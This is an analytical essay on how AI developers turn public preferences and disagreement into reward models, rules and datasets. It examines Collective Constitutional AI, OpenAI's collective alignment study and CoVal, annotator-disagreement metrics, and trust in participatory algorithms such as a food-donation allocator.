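A set of reward models can match how people split on every pair of answers and still get their favourites wrong. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half put B first and nobody puts A first. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, so a perfectly calibrated set might represent the wrong one. To avoid this, a developer would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best of several.

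Calibration can also preserve views that a developer would rather leave out. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme reward models with a limited increase in error, but the limit is loose. One version of the guarantee allows the error to rise from 0.01 to about 0.12. They don't recommend mirroring the public on highly contested issues. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer there, although neutral wording can itself be biased.

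### Personal preferences instead of pooled ones

Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly because they worry that a separate model for every user would create echo chambers. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should accept that risk and manage it, because training on pooled preferences produces a chatbot for an average user who may not exist. For example, if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the chatbot gives everyone direct answers.

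The problem grows when people differ in several ways. Suppose people also split 60–40 on length and on formality, and the three preferences are unrelated. A chatbot that followed the majority each time would suit only about 22% of people on all three. Developers could personalise a chatbot to suit nearly everyone, either by keeping a profile of each user or by adding a small set of adjustable parameters per user to a shared model. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

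The case is convincing for length and tone, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. It is weaker when a user wants to know what is true or what others think. A system that has learned someone's opinions may repeat them, and the user may take the agreement as confirmation. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people. A system could please every user without telling any of them that others disagree.

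Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in their current views or help a company manipulate them, and proposes limits. Style, tone and technical level can vary freely. Value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users inspect and correct what the system has learned about them, and making sure they still see opposing views. Factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone. Gârbacea adds that training on pooled preferences also narrows opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by almost 70%.

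The line between style and fact is hard to maintain because Gârbacea also lets a system adapt emphasis. A resident might believe, for example, that newcomers get all the council's flats. A personalised chatbot could open with a true story about a newcomer who got one last month, and mention only at the end that most flats went to people who had lived in the town for decades. His false belief would probably grow stronger, even though every sentence was accurate. Gârbacea's proposed limits haven't been tested, so it isn't known how well they would prevent this.

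### People whom personal models predict badly

Personalisation is supposed to help people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether models that predict individual annotators' ratings work for such people (*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, 2026). They gathered 46 datasets in which annotators had rated English texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. They hid 5% of the ratings in each dataset and had 15 algorithms predict them.

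The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with other annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a rise of 250. If the typical error were 20 points for an annotator with average disagreement, it would be about 25 points for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more.

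The researchers had also expected the algorithms to do worse on people who had rated fewer texts, but found no significant effect. This suggests that the algorithms rely heavily on other people's ratings, which let them guess a typical person's rating with little information about that person.

Some of the contrary annotators may have been careless. People who click at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict, and the study can't distinguish them from people with firm but unusual views. It is also correlational, and it didn't use large language models to make the predictions. Still, a developer shouldn't assume from a good average score that personalisation serves minorities well, because the average could hide poor results for the people whom pooled training had already failed.

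### How majority labels hide disagreement

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide disagreement completely. Suppose that 95 of 100 people favour the same answer to one question, and 55 favour the same answer to another. A system that gives the majority's answer to both scores 100% if the developer marks it against majority labels. But a randomly chosen person has a 95% chance of agreeing with it on the first question and a 55% chance on the second, an average of 75%. No system that gives everyone the same answer could raise that average.

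Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to calculate the lower figure. They couldn't just compare a system's decisions with every recorded answer, because some of those answers are slips. They therefore tried to work out each annotator's usual answer, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. If people depart from their usual answer with probability p, two answers by the same person to the same question will differ with probability:

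r = 2p(1 − p)

Asking people the same question more than once shows how often they contradict themselves (r), which gives the chance that an answer differs from the person's usual one (p). In a large dataset of online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments where 55–60% of annotators agreed, so p was about 18%. If the recorded answers on such a comment split 60–40, the usual answers would split about 65–35. Gordon and colleagues scored classifiers against a sample of these estimated usual answers. For datasets without repeated questions, they estimated p from patterns in how different annotators answered.

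The table shows the scores of an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer. The toxicity scores measure how well a classifier separates toxic comments from others, not the percentage it labels correctly. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Scored against majority labels | Scored against individuals' usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a comment is toxic | 1.0 | 0.73 |
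| Whether an article is credible | 100% | 62.6% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 100% | 79.5% |
| What a picture shows | 100% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning a word has in a sentence | 100% | 99.7% |

The score hardly changed for word meanings, where nearly everyone agrees, and fell most for credibility and toxicity. Gordon and colleagues also tested a real toxicity classifier with a popular design, and its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The imaginary classifier scored only slightly higher, so training the real one to predict the majority better would barely raise its score.

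They also found that the imaginary classifier, which always agrees with the majority, caught only 49% of the individual judgments that a comment was toxic. This is more troubling than the fall in the headline score. The rest of those judgments came from people the majority had outvoted. Some of them may have been oversensitive, but others may have recognised an insult that most annotators missed.

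The figures depend on the estimate of p. The imaginary classifier's toxicity score was 0.81 with the method based on patterns among annotators and 0.70 with no correction for slips. The credibility data covered only 50 articles and 26 online workers. In a check on comments that the same people had marked at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy measured against people's usual answers. The scores also count every disagreement as a failure, although a person may find a decision acceptable without having chosen it. These uncertainties don't explain the contrast between toxicity and word meanings.

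A manager who reads that a classifier scores 0.97 may expect users to accept nearly all its decisions. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the score may warrant trust in one contract, that the system predicts the majority's label, but it doesn't warrant trust in another, that the system will make decisions most users accept.

Some researchers drop contested examples from their data, which improves the score, but similar examples will still come up when the system is used. Gordon and colleagues recommend using a small pilot to calculate the best achievable score before building anything. If that score is low, the developer can clarify the question or plan what the system should do when people disagree.

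### Disagreement as a warning

Recorded disagreement can tell a system when to stop acting alone. The developer first trains a model to predict, for a new case, what share of people would give each answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, describe several models of this kind in a survey of research on annotator disagreement. The developer then sets thresholds. A website might remove a comment automatically if the model predicts that at least 90% of people would call it toxic, and keep it if the model predicts at most 10%. For cases in between, the system can respond in three ways:

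- It can give a warning, such as "people are divided on this: about 55 in 100 would call it toxic".
- It can abstain, leaving the comment up without a label.
- It can refer the case to a moderator.

A system that answered the 95–5 question and referred the 55–45 one would agree with a random person 95% of the time when it did answer, compared with 75% if it answered both. But it would answer only half the questions, and someone would have to deal with the rest. A moderator who decides the 55–45 question will still disappoint at least 45 people in 100. Referral makes sense if the moderator can look at the context, hear from the people involved and explain the decision, but it achieves little if she has ten seconds for each comment.

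The predicted split among people is different from the system's confidence in its own answer. A model can predict a 55–45 split with near certainty. It can also predict the split badly for unfamiliar cases, so that a warning about disagreement fails to appear when users need it.

A warning also doesn't explain why people disagree. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators. If a comment is ambiguous or lacks context, the system should ask for more information. If the instructions are vague, the developer should rewrite them. Annotators may also make mistakes, and the survey cites a study of four tasks in which they gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Once these causes are ruled out, the remaining disagreement is more likely to come from differences in people's values or experience, and the system then has good reason to show several views or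 let a person decide. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) warns that such disagreement affects even tasks that seem objective.

Disagreement is a much less reliable sign of factual error. It can prompt a useful check when people have separate sources of knowledge, but if they all share a mistake, they will agree and nothing will be flagged. The council's residents might disagree sharply about families and waiting times, which would flag the points for review, but all fail to notice that the risk predictions were wrong.

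Even when people disagree about a fact, the size of the split may not indicate whether the majority is right. In the earlier jury example, 70% of residents were right where the council's records were a fair guide, and 70% were wrong where the records were misleading. Both kinds of case show the same 70–30 split, so a warning based on disagreement would be the same for both.

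## What happens when a developer turns public input into rules for a model?

When developers train a model on choices between answers, they produce nothing that the public can read and dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a written list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of hired annotators. But someone has to turn what people say into rules, and the model has to follow them. In three such projects by the chatbot developers Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer made many of the decisions involved in turning the public's answers into rules.

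### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the result was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles from the public. They recruited a group of 1,002 adults that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

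Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven based on the constitution Anthropic already used. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a model's principles doesn't give it a way to report a crime. That is a sensible reason, but removing the statement meant that the final list couldn't show how many people wanted such a system.

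To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into groups that had voted alike, and found two. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 70% in B has about 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

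*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The measure stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of the people in each group used wheelchairs, and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90 and pass easily.

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and thought training was more likely to work if the new one was about as long as the old. The cut-off therefore had little to do with how much support a principle ought to have.

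Huang and colleagues then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Any polite answer satisfies the original statement, but the instruction requires the model to choose the more respectful of two answers even when both are polite. The researchers acknowledge that every step of this kind could make the principles a less faithful record of what people wanted. They also didn't ask participants what should happen when two principles conflict, and left that to the model.

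### How the public model differed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

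The models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. Paid raters who talked to both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. In a comparison of harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which means raters picked one over the other only about 53% of the time. It isn't clear which model did better, because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

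The clearest difference was in social bias. One test gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it answers with a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. That fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but Anthropic's staff could have written the same principle themselves. The experiment compared two models, each trained on a different list of principles, so it can't separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of this list's contents.

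The public model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which people taking a survey seldom do. So if the public wants a chatbot that keeps out of politics, a model that follows the public's principles can give answers less like the public's own.

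The public model was more forthcoming on questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. It also cited earlier work in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, but specific ones gave finer control. Much of the public's list was general, like the instruction to be respectful.

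*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against rules that developers had published. In the main comparison, a model from each company judged that company's own model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its constitution 84% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time, but scored lower on some important ones, such as avoiding political manipulation. Because these tests used other rules, they don't show how often a model trained on the public's constitution would break its principles.

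### OpenAI's collective alignment study

The Model Spec is a long public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. It contains rules that nobody can override, defaults that users can change, and examples of good and bad answers. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had already informed some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August.

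About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Three responses came from a model that OpenAI had told to represent different views of the best answer, which helps to avoid the near-identical candidates that Zhang and colleagues found in other datasets. The fourth was an ordinary answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

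To compare people's choices with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses accordingly. On average, people agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

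The 80% figure reflects a model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI quotes a line saying that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could support quite different rankings. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences. The model may sometimes have ranked an answer highly because people tend to like such answers, whatever the Spec required. That would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

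An average can also hide who disagreed. If every participant differed from the Spec on one question in five, agreement would be 80%. It would also be 80% if four-fifths of participants agreed with the Spec on everything and the rest on nothing. The second case would be much more worrying, and changing a few rules would not fix it.

### From rankings to changes in the Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in people's rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept the ones that brought GPT-5 Thinking's rankings closer to people's. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed preferences that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a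 chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people.

The automated method used GPT-5 Thinking's rankings both to find the problem and to confirm the solution. A proposal could pass because it suits how that model interprets the Spec. OpenAI warns that a different model could produce different results.

Staff then adopted some of the proposals and deferred or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content on any topic for a broad audience, under the same condition, and explicitly includes content about a particular politician, party or campaign. The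 word "general" had left it unclear whether a user could ask for a speech in favour of a named candidate.

According to the same summary, OpenAI did not adopt two requests that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

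The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. A participant who sees one message written for retired teachers may reasonably find it harmless. The danger is that someone could send millions of them, which nothing in the task would have prompted participants to consider. OpenAI accepts that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. That is a reason not to treat their answers as votes on a policy, but it also applies to the answers OpenAI agreed with. If OpenAI discounts public opinion only when it disagrees, it will learn little from asking.

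The most serious weakness is that participants never saw the final proposals. They ranked answers to particular prompts, and OpenAI inferred which general rules they would support. A council doing the same might show residents ten pairs of applicants, conclude from their choices that each year of waiting should count for six points, and change the formula without telling anyone the number. Some residents might have chosen the man who had waited nine years because of his illness rather than his wait. OpenAI says it would have had to go back and ask people to find out what they really thought of a change.

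OpenAI names other limits of the study. It looked for preferences that most participants shared and left the questions that divided them for later research. The prompts influenced what people could complain about. Because models carried out so many steps, people may find the process hard to follow and doubt its legitimacy.

OpenAI updated the Spec on September 12, 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The most prominent changes concerned systems that act on a user's behalf, and the notes attribute "several other improvements" to public input. The notes on three later updates, the last in August 2026, mention no further input from this process.

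### Whether OpenAI's models follow the new rules

Changing the Spec does not by itself change a chatbot. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI wants up to three months in the future, so training can lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach a model something inconsistent with the Spec, or produce the right answers in tests but the wrong ones in unfamiliar situations.

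In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

We can learn little about the consultation from these figures. GPT-5 Thinking came out before the September update and still scored highest of the models tested. The prompts are also mostly simple, with fewer than three for each requirement, so they can't test any single revised rule well. Above all, the test measures whether a model does what the Spec requires. To find out whether it does what participants wanted, OpenAI would have to show them the model's answers.

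### CoVal

OpenAI had also collected the reasons behind people's rankings. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (the answer should definitely avoid this) to 10 (the answer should definitely do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the results into a public dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

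One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted an answer to cite real trials, give arguments on both sides and discuss whether people would work less, without hinting that poor people are lazy. A developer who had only their rankings would have to guess these preferences.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest total that any response could reach. A criterion's weight depends on its average rating and on how many people rated it:

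weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people give "cites real trials" an average rating of 6. Its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. One participant adds "explains the history of the idea" and rates it 8, so its weight is 8. Another adds "hints that poor people are lazy" and rates it −5. The highest possible total is 12 + 8 = 20, so a response that only cites real trials scores 12/20, or 0.6. If it also hints that poor people are lazy, it scores 7/20, or 0.35.

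The fourth root keeps popular criteria from vastly outweighing the rest, but it gives individuals a lot of influence. In this example, the opinion of 16 people counts only one and a half times as much as one person's opinion about history. No other participant could disagree with that person, because participants never saw each other's criteria.

A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, merges overlapping criteria and selects the highest-rated ones that it classifies as compatible. A response's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. The shorter version is easier to use, but it leaves out some of the disagreement in the full version. For a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, some participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection, and some wanted a neutral tone without scolding.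 The shorter version includes neither criterion.

In another case, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, the chatbot should avoid expressing personal opinions and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two instructions are hard to combine, and a parent with traditional beliefs would probably regard the second as taking sides. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

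### How well the criteria predict people's choices

To test the scores, the researchers brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. For 140 of the prompts, each person ranked three responses: the original favourite, a version a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version it had rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for new and returning participants.

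Some mismatch between the scores and individual choices was unavoidable because people disagreed with one another. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. They also did better when the gap between two scores was large. All three responses came from the same original, so many of the choices were probably close.

The 75% warrants less confidence than it may appear to. On the original responses, the same comparison gave 61% for the full list of criteria and 58% for the short one, even though participants had written the criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the responses differed. Still, how well the criteria work seems to depend a good deal on which responses are being compared.

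The researchers also scored five versions of OpenAI's models, and all scored well above 50%. An internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. The scores are useful for finding what an answer lacks. When a user asked for help adopting a Guatemalan child using forged papers, two models refused, but only one explained the legal penalties and suggested a qualified source of advice.

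No model in the study had learned from the criteria, so the results don't show what would happen if one did. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it might learn to write long answers that address each criterion superficially. They present CoVal as a tool for research and diagnosis, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Voting and deliberation

In all three projects, people mostly gave their opinions alone. Polis let Americans read one another's statements, but they could respond only by voting or writing another statement. Huang and colleagues contrast social choice theory with theories of deliberation, which hold that people should first discuss their reasons, as members of a citizens' jury do. Someone who has never thought about political targeting may change her mind once another participant describes it.

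Discussion among thousands of people is hard to organise. To try to make it easier, researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups in the UK each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to choose a statement, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

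Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. Unlike OpenAI's participants, these participants saw the text written on their behalf and could object to it.

A statement that everyone accepts may still be too vague to use as a rule. After an hour's discussion, residents might all endorse "homes should go to those in greatest need" and still disagree about whether that means the mother of two or the man who has waited nine years. A developer would also have to reword such statements and train a model on them, as with the principles on Polis. The experiments dealt with political questions and didn't change how any chatbot behaves, so they don't show that deliberation produces better rules for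 one. The machine also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

A developer could combine the methods. A large survey can find the questions people disagree on, smaller groups can discuss them and draft rules, and the original participants can vote on the drafts. The vote is the cheapest step, and it would have dealt with the main weakness in OpenAI's study.

### Who keeps the final decision

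The three projects gave participants different amounts of control over the agenda, but none gave them the power to decide.

| | Who chose the questions | Who had the last word | Check on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers set the topic and the opening statements; participants wrote most of the others | The researchers, who selected and reworded the principles | Tests of ability, bias, helpfulness and harm, but none of whether the model followed each principle |
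| OpenAI's study | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | A test of compliance with the whole Spec, without the participants |
| CoVal | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria | OpenAI's researchers for the dataset; no rule depended on it | Scores for existing models, none trained on the criteria |

In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence and had no authority. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that staff from many departments approve the final version. A developer has good reasons to keep a veto. It has to answer for the harm its system does, and it may know about risks that it can't explain in a survey. But staff have other interests too. One of the three goals in the Spec's introduction is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". If staff reject a participant's proposal, the participant can't easily tell whether it was dangerous or merely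 bad for the company.

Political content is the hardest case because OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Spec on it, and Coyne thinks the public's input on it should bind developers. A vote among 1,000 people who had not discussed the subject would be a poor basis for a binding rule. The vote would be a stronger basis if participants had first discussed the subject and seen the text they were voting on.

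A developer can also let the public make part of the decision. The council could announce before its survey that it will not allow points for race, that its own staff will handle the risk predictions, and that it will adopt whatever value between three and six points residents choose for each year of waiting. Residents would then know which question they were deciding and could check afterwards whether the council had kept its word.

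## Does a say in a system's design make people trust it more than they should?

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects, staff decided how to use people's answers. WeBuildAI gave its participants more control, because their votes directly rank the organisations that might receive each food donation. Participants said they trusted the algorithm more because they had helped build it. Whether that extra trust was warranted depends on what they trusted the algorithm to do.

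### How the food charity's algorithm works

Lee and colleagues built 23 models of people's priorities: three for the charity's staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. The process had five steps:

1. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The descriptions included the driving time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor.
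2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules, by assigning points to the same factors. Most of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, so that the program could learn from their more settled views.
3. The researchers showed these participants both models and the cases where the two disagreed. Ten people chose the model that the program had learned, and five chose their own rules.
4. Participants proposed how many votes each group should have. On average, they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.
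5. When a donation arrives, the models vote on it. A dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

Each staff member's model had about 15 votes in every 100, while each recipient organisation's model had three. Participants chose this unequal split themselves because they thought staff knew the whole operation best.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. Human dispatchers had sent about 5% of donations to the half of the recipient organisations that got the least food. The algorithm would have sent them about 20%. It would also have cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5 and sent more food to poor neighbourhoods.

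These results don't show that participation made the algorithm better. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did, so some of the improvement may come from breaking the dispatchers' habit of picking organisations they had dealt with recently. Unlike random choice, the algorithm favoured poor neighbourhoods, but a designer working alone could also have given extra weight to poverty, and the study didn't include such an algorithm for comparison. Because this was a simulation, it couldn't show whether the chosen organisations would have accepted the food.

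### Why participants trusted it

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups had increased their trust. They had volunteered for the project, and the researchers didn't interview a comparison group of non-participants, so the study can't measure how much participation raised trust, and the reasons people gave are more informative.

One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions. After seeing the work that went into his models and how well they performed, he said he "wholeheartedly" trusted it. He had good reason to trust the models as copies of his own priorities, since a bad copy would have made mistakes he could see. But his priorities don't determine which organisation can use a donation. A manager at a donor organisation considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the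 researchers, so he would probably have trusted it even if it had a programming error he couldn't see.

Another volunteer came to trust the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but was glad that a person would make the final decision. By taking part, she had learned the charity's priorities, and it was reasonable for her to trust it less.

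Participants' votes couldn't make up for information that the algorithm lacked. Stakeholders had told the researchers that it mattered how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but this was not among the algorithm's eight factors. Even if every model voted exactly as its owner wished, the algorithm could still send salad to a food pantry that couldn't distribute it before it spoiled, a mistake that a dispatcher who knew the pantry might notice.

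### Public judgements in kidney exchange

Factual mistakes can also enter a system through people's answers about values. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 289 online participants compared eight invented patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6% of theirs.

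These judgements only break ties, such as when two patients could each swap donors with a third but only one swap can go ahead. Either swap gives two people a kidney, so the public's ranking determines which swap goes ahead.

In simulations, the software matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the ranking to break ties. But with the ranking, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the difference fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, and for them the effect was large.

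Some participants may have ranked cancer patients lower because they expected them to die sooner. That is a medical prediction, and the survey didn't tell people the prognosis. The paper recommends that whoever sets priorities for a real exchange have access to expert advice on such medical questions. Without it, a patient could reasonably trust that the software follows the public's ranking, but not that the ranking is based on sound medicine.

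### What happens when people can adjust an algorithm

Interviews can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of everything else participants learned. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested in experiments whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more if they could modify it slightly.

Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a mathematics test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. Most could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816.

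| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

A small amount of control had about the same effect as a larger amount. People who could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.33 percentiles on average. In both studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, because more of them used it.

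A third study, with 818 participants, tested whether control also changed people's opinion of the model. Half the participants had to accept the model's predictions for ten forecasts, and the other half could adjust them. Everyone then learned how accurate their forecasts had been and chose a method for making ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the predictions were more confident in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of the others.

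The model was the same for everyone, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Trust is warranted only if a system's actual trustworthiness causes it, so the extra confidence looks unwarranted. But people who made their own forecasts may have learned from feedback that they were worse at the task than they had thought, which would be a good reason to prefer the model. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they received no such feedback.

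Greater use also doesn't always mean greater trust, since people may just dislike giving up control. In a further experiment, people could use forecasts from another participant instead of an algorithm. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes similar research in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents clearly performed better than they did.

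### When the extra use is a gain

People's reasons for using an algorithm may seem unimportant if it is more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide. In the second round of the third study, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who made limited adjustments to the model were off by 17.9, about the same as those who left it alone. Some of the gap may reflect who chose which method, since people chose their own. Still, Dietvorst and colleagues make a good case for letting people make some forecasts slightly worse if more of them then use the model.

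Getting more people to use an algorithm by giving them some control over it reduces error only if the algorithm forecasts better than they do. Suppose that this control raises the share of people using the algorithm from 47% to 70%, and that people's own forecasts are off by 24 points. If the algorithm is off by 18, the average error across everyone falls from 21.2 to 19.8. If the algorithm is off by 30, the same increase in use raises the average error from 26.8 to 28.2.

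The experiments didn't test an algorithm worse than people's own judgement, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might reject a model much less accurate than the one tested. Participants also knew the model's average error before they chose, whereas someone who answers a council's survey usually has no such figure.

Adjusting a forecast is also different from helping to design a system. A housing officer who can overrule the council's ranking is in a similar position to these participants, because she can change the result in front of her. A resident whose answer is one of a thousand has much less control over any one decision and may respond differently.

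### Trust in fairness and trust in accuracy

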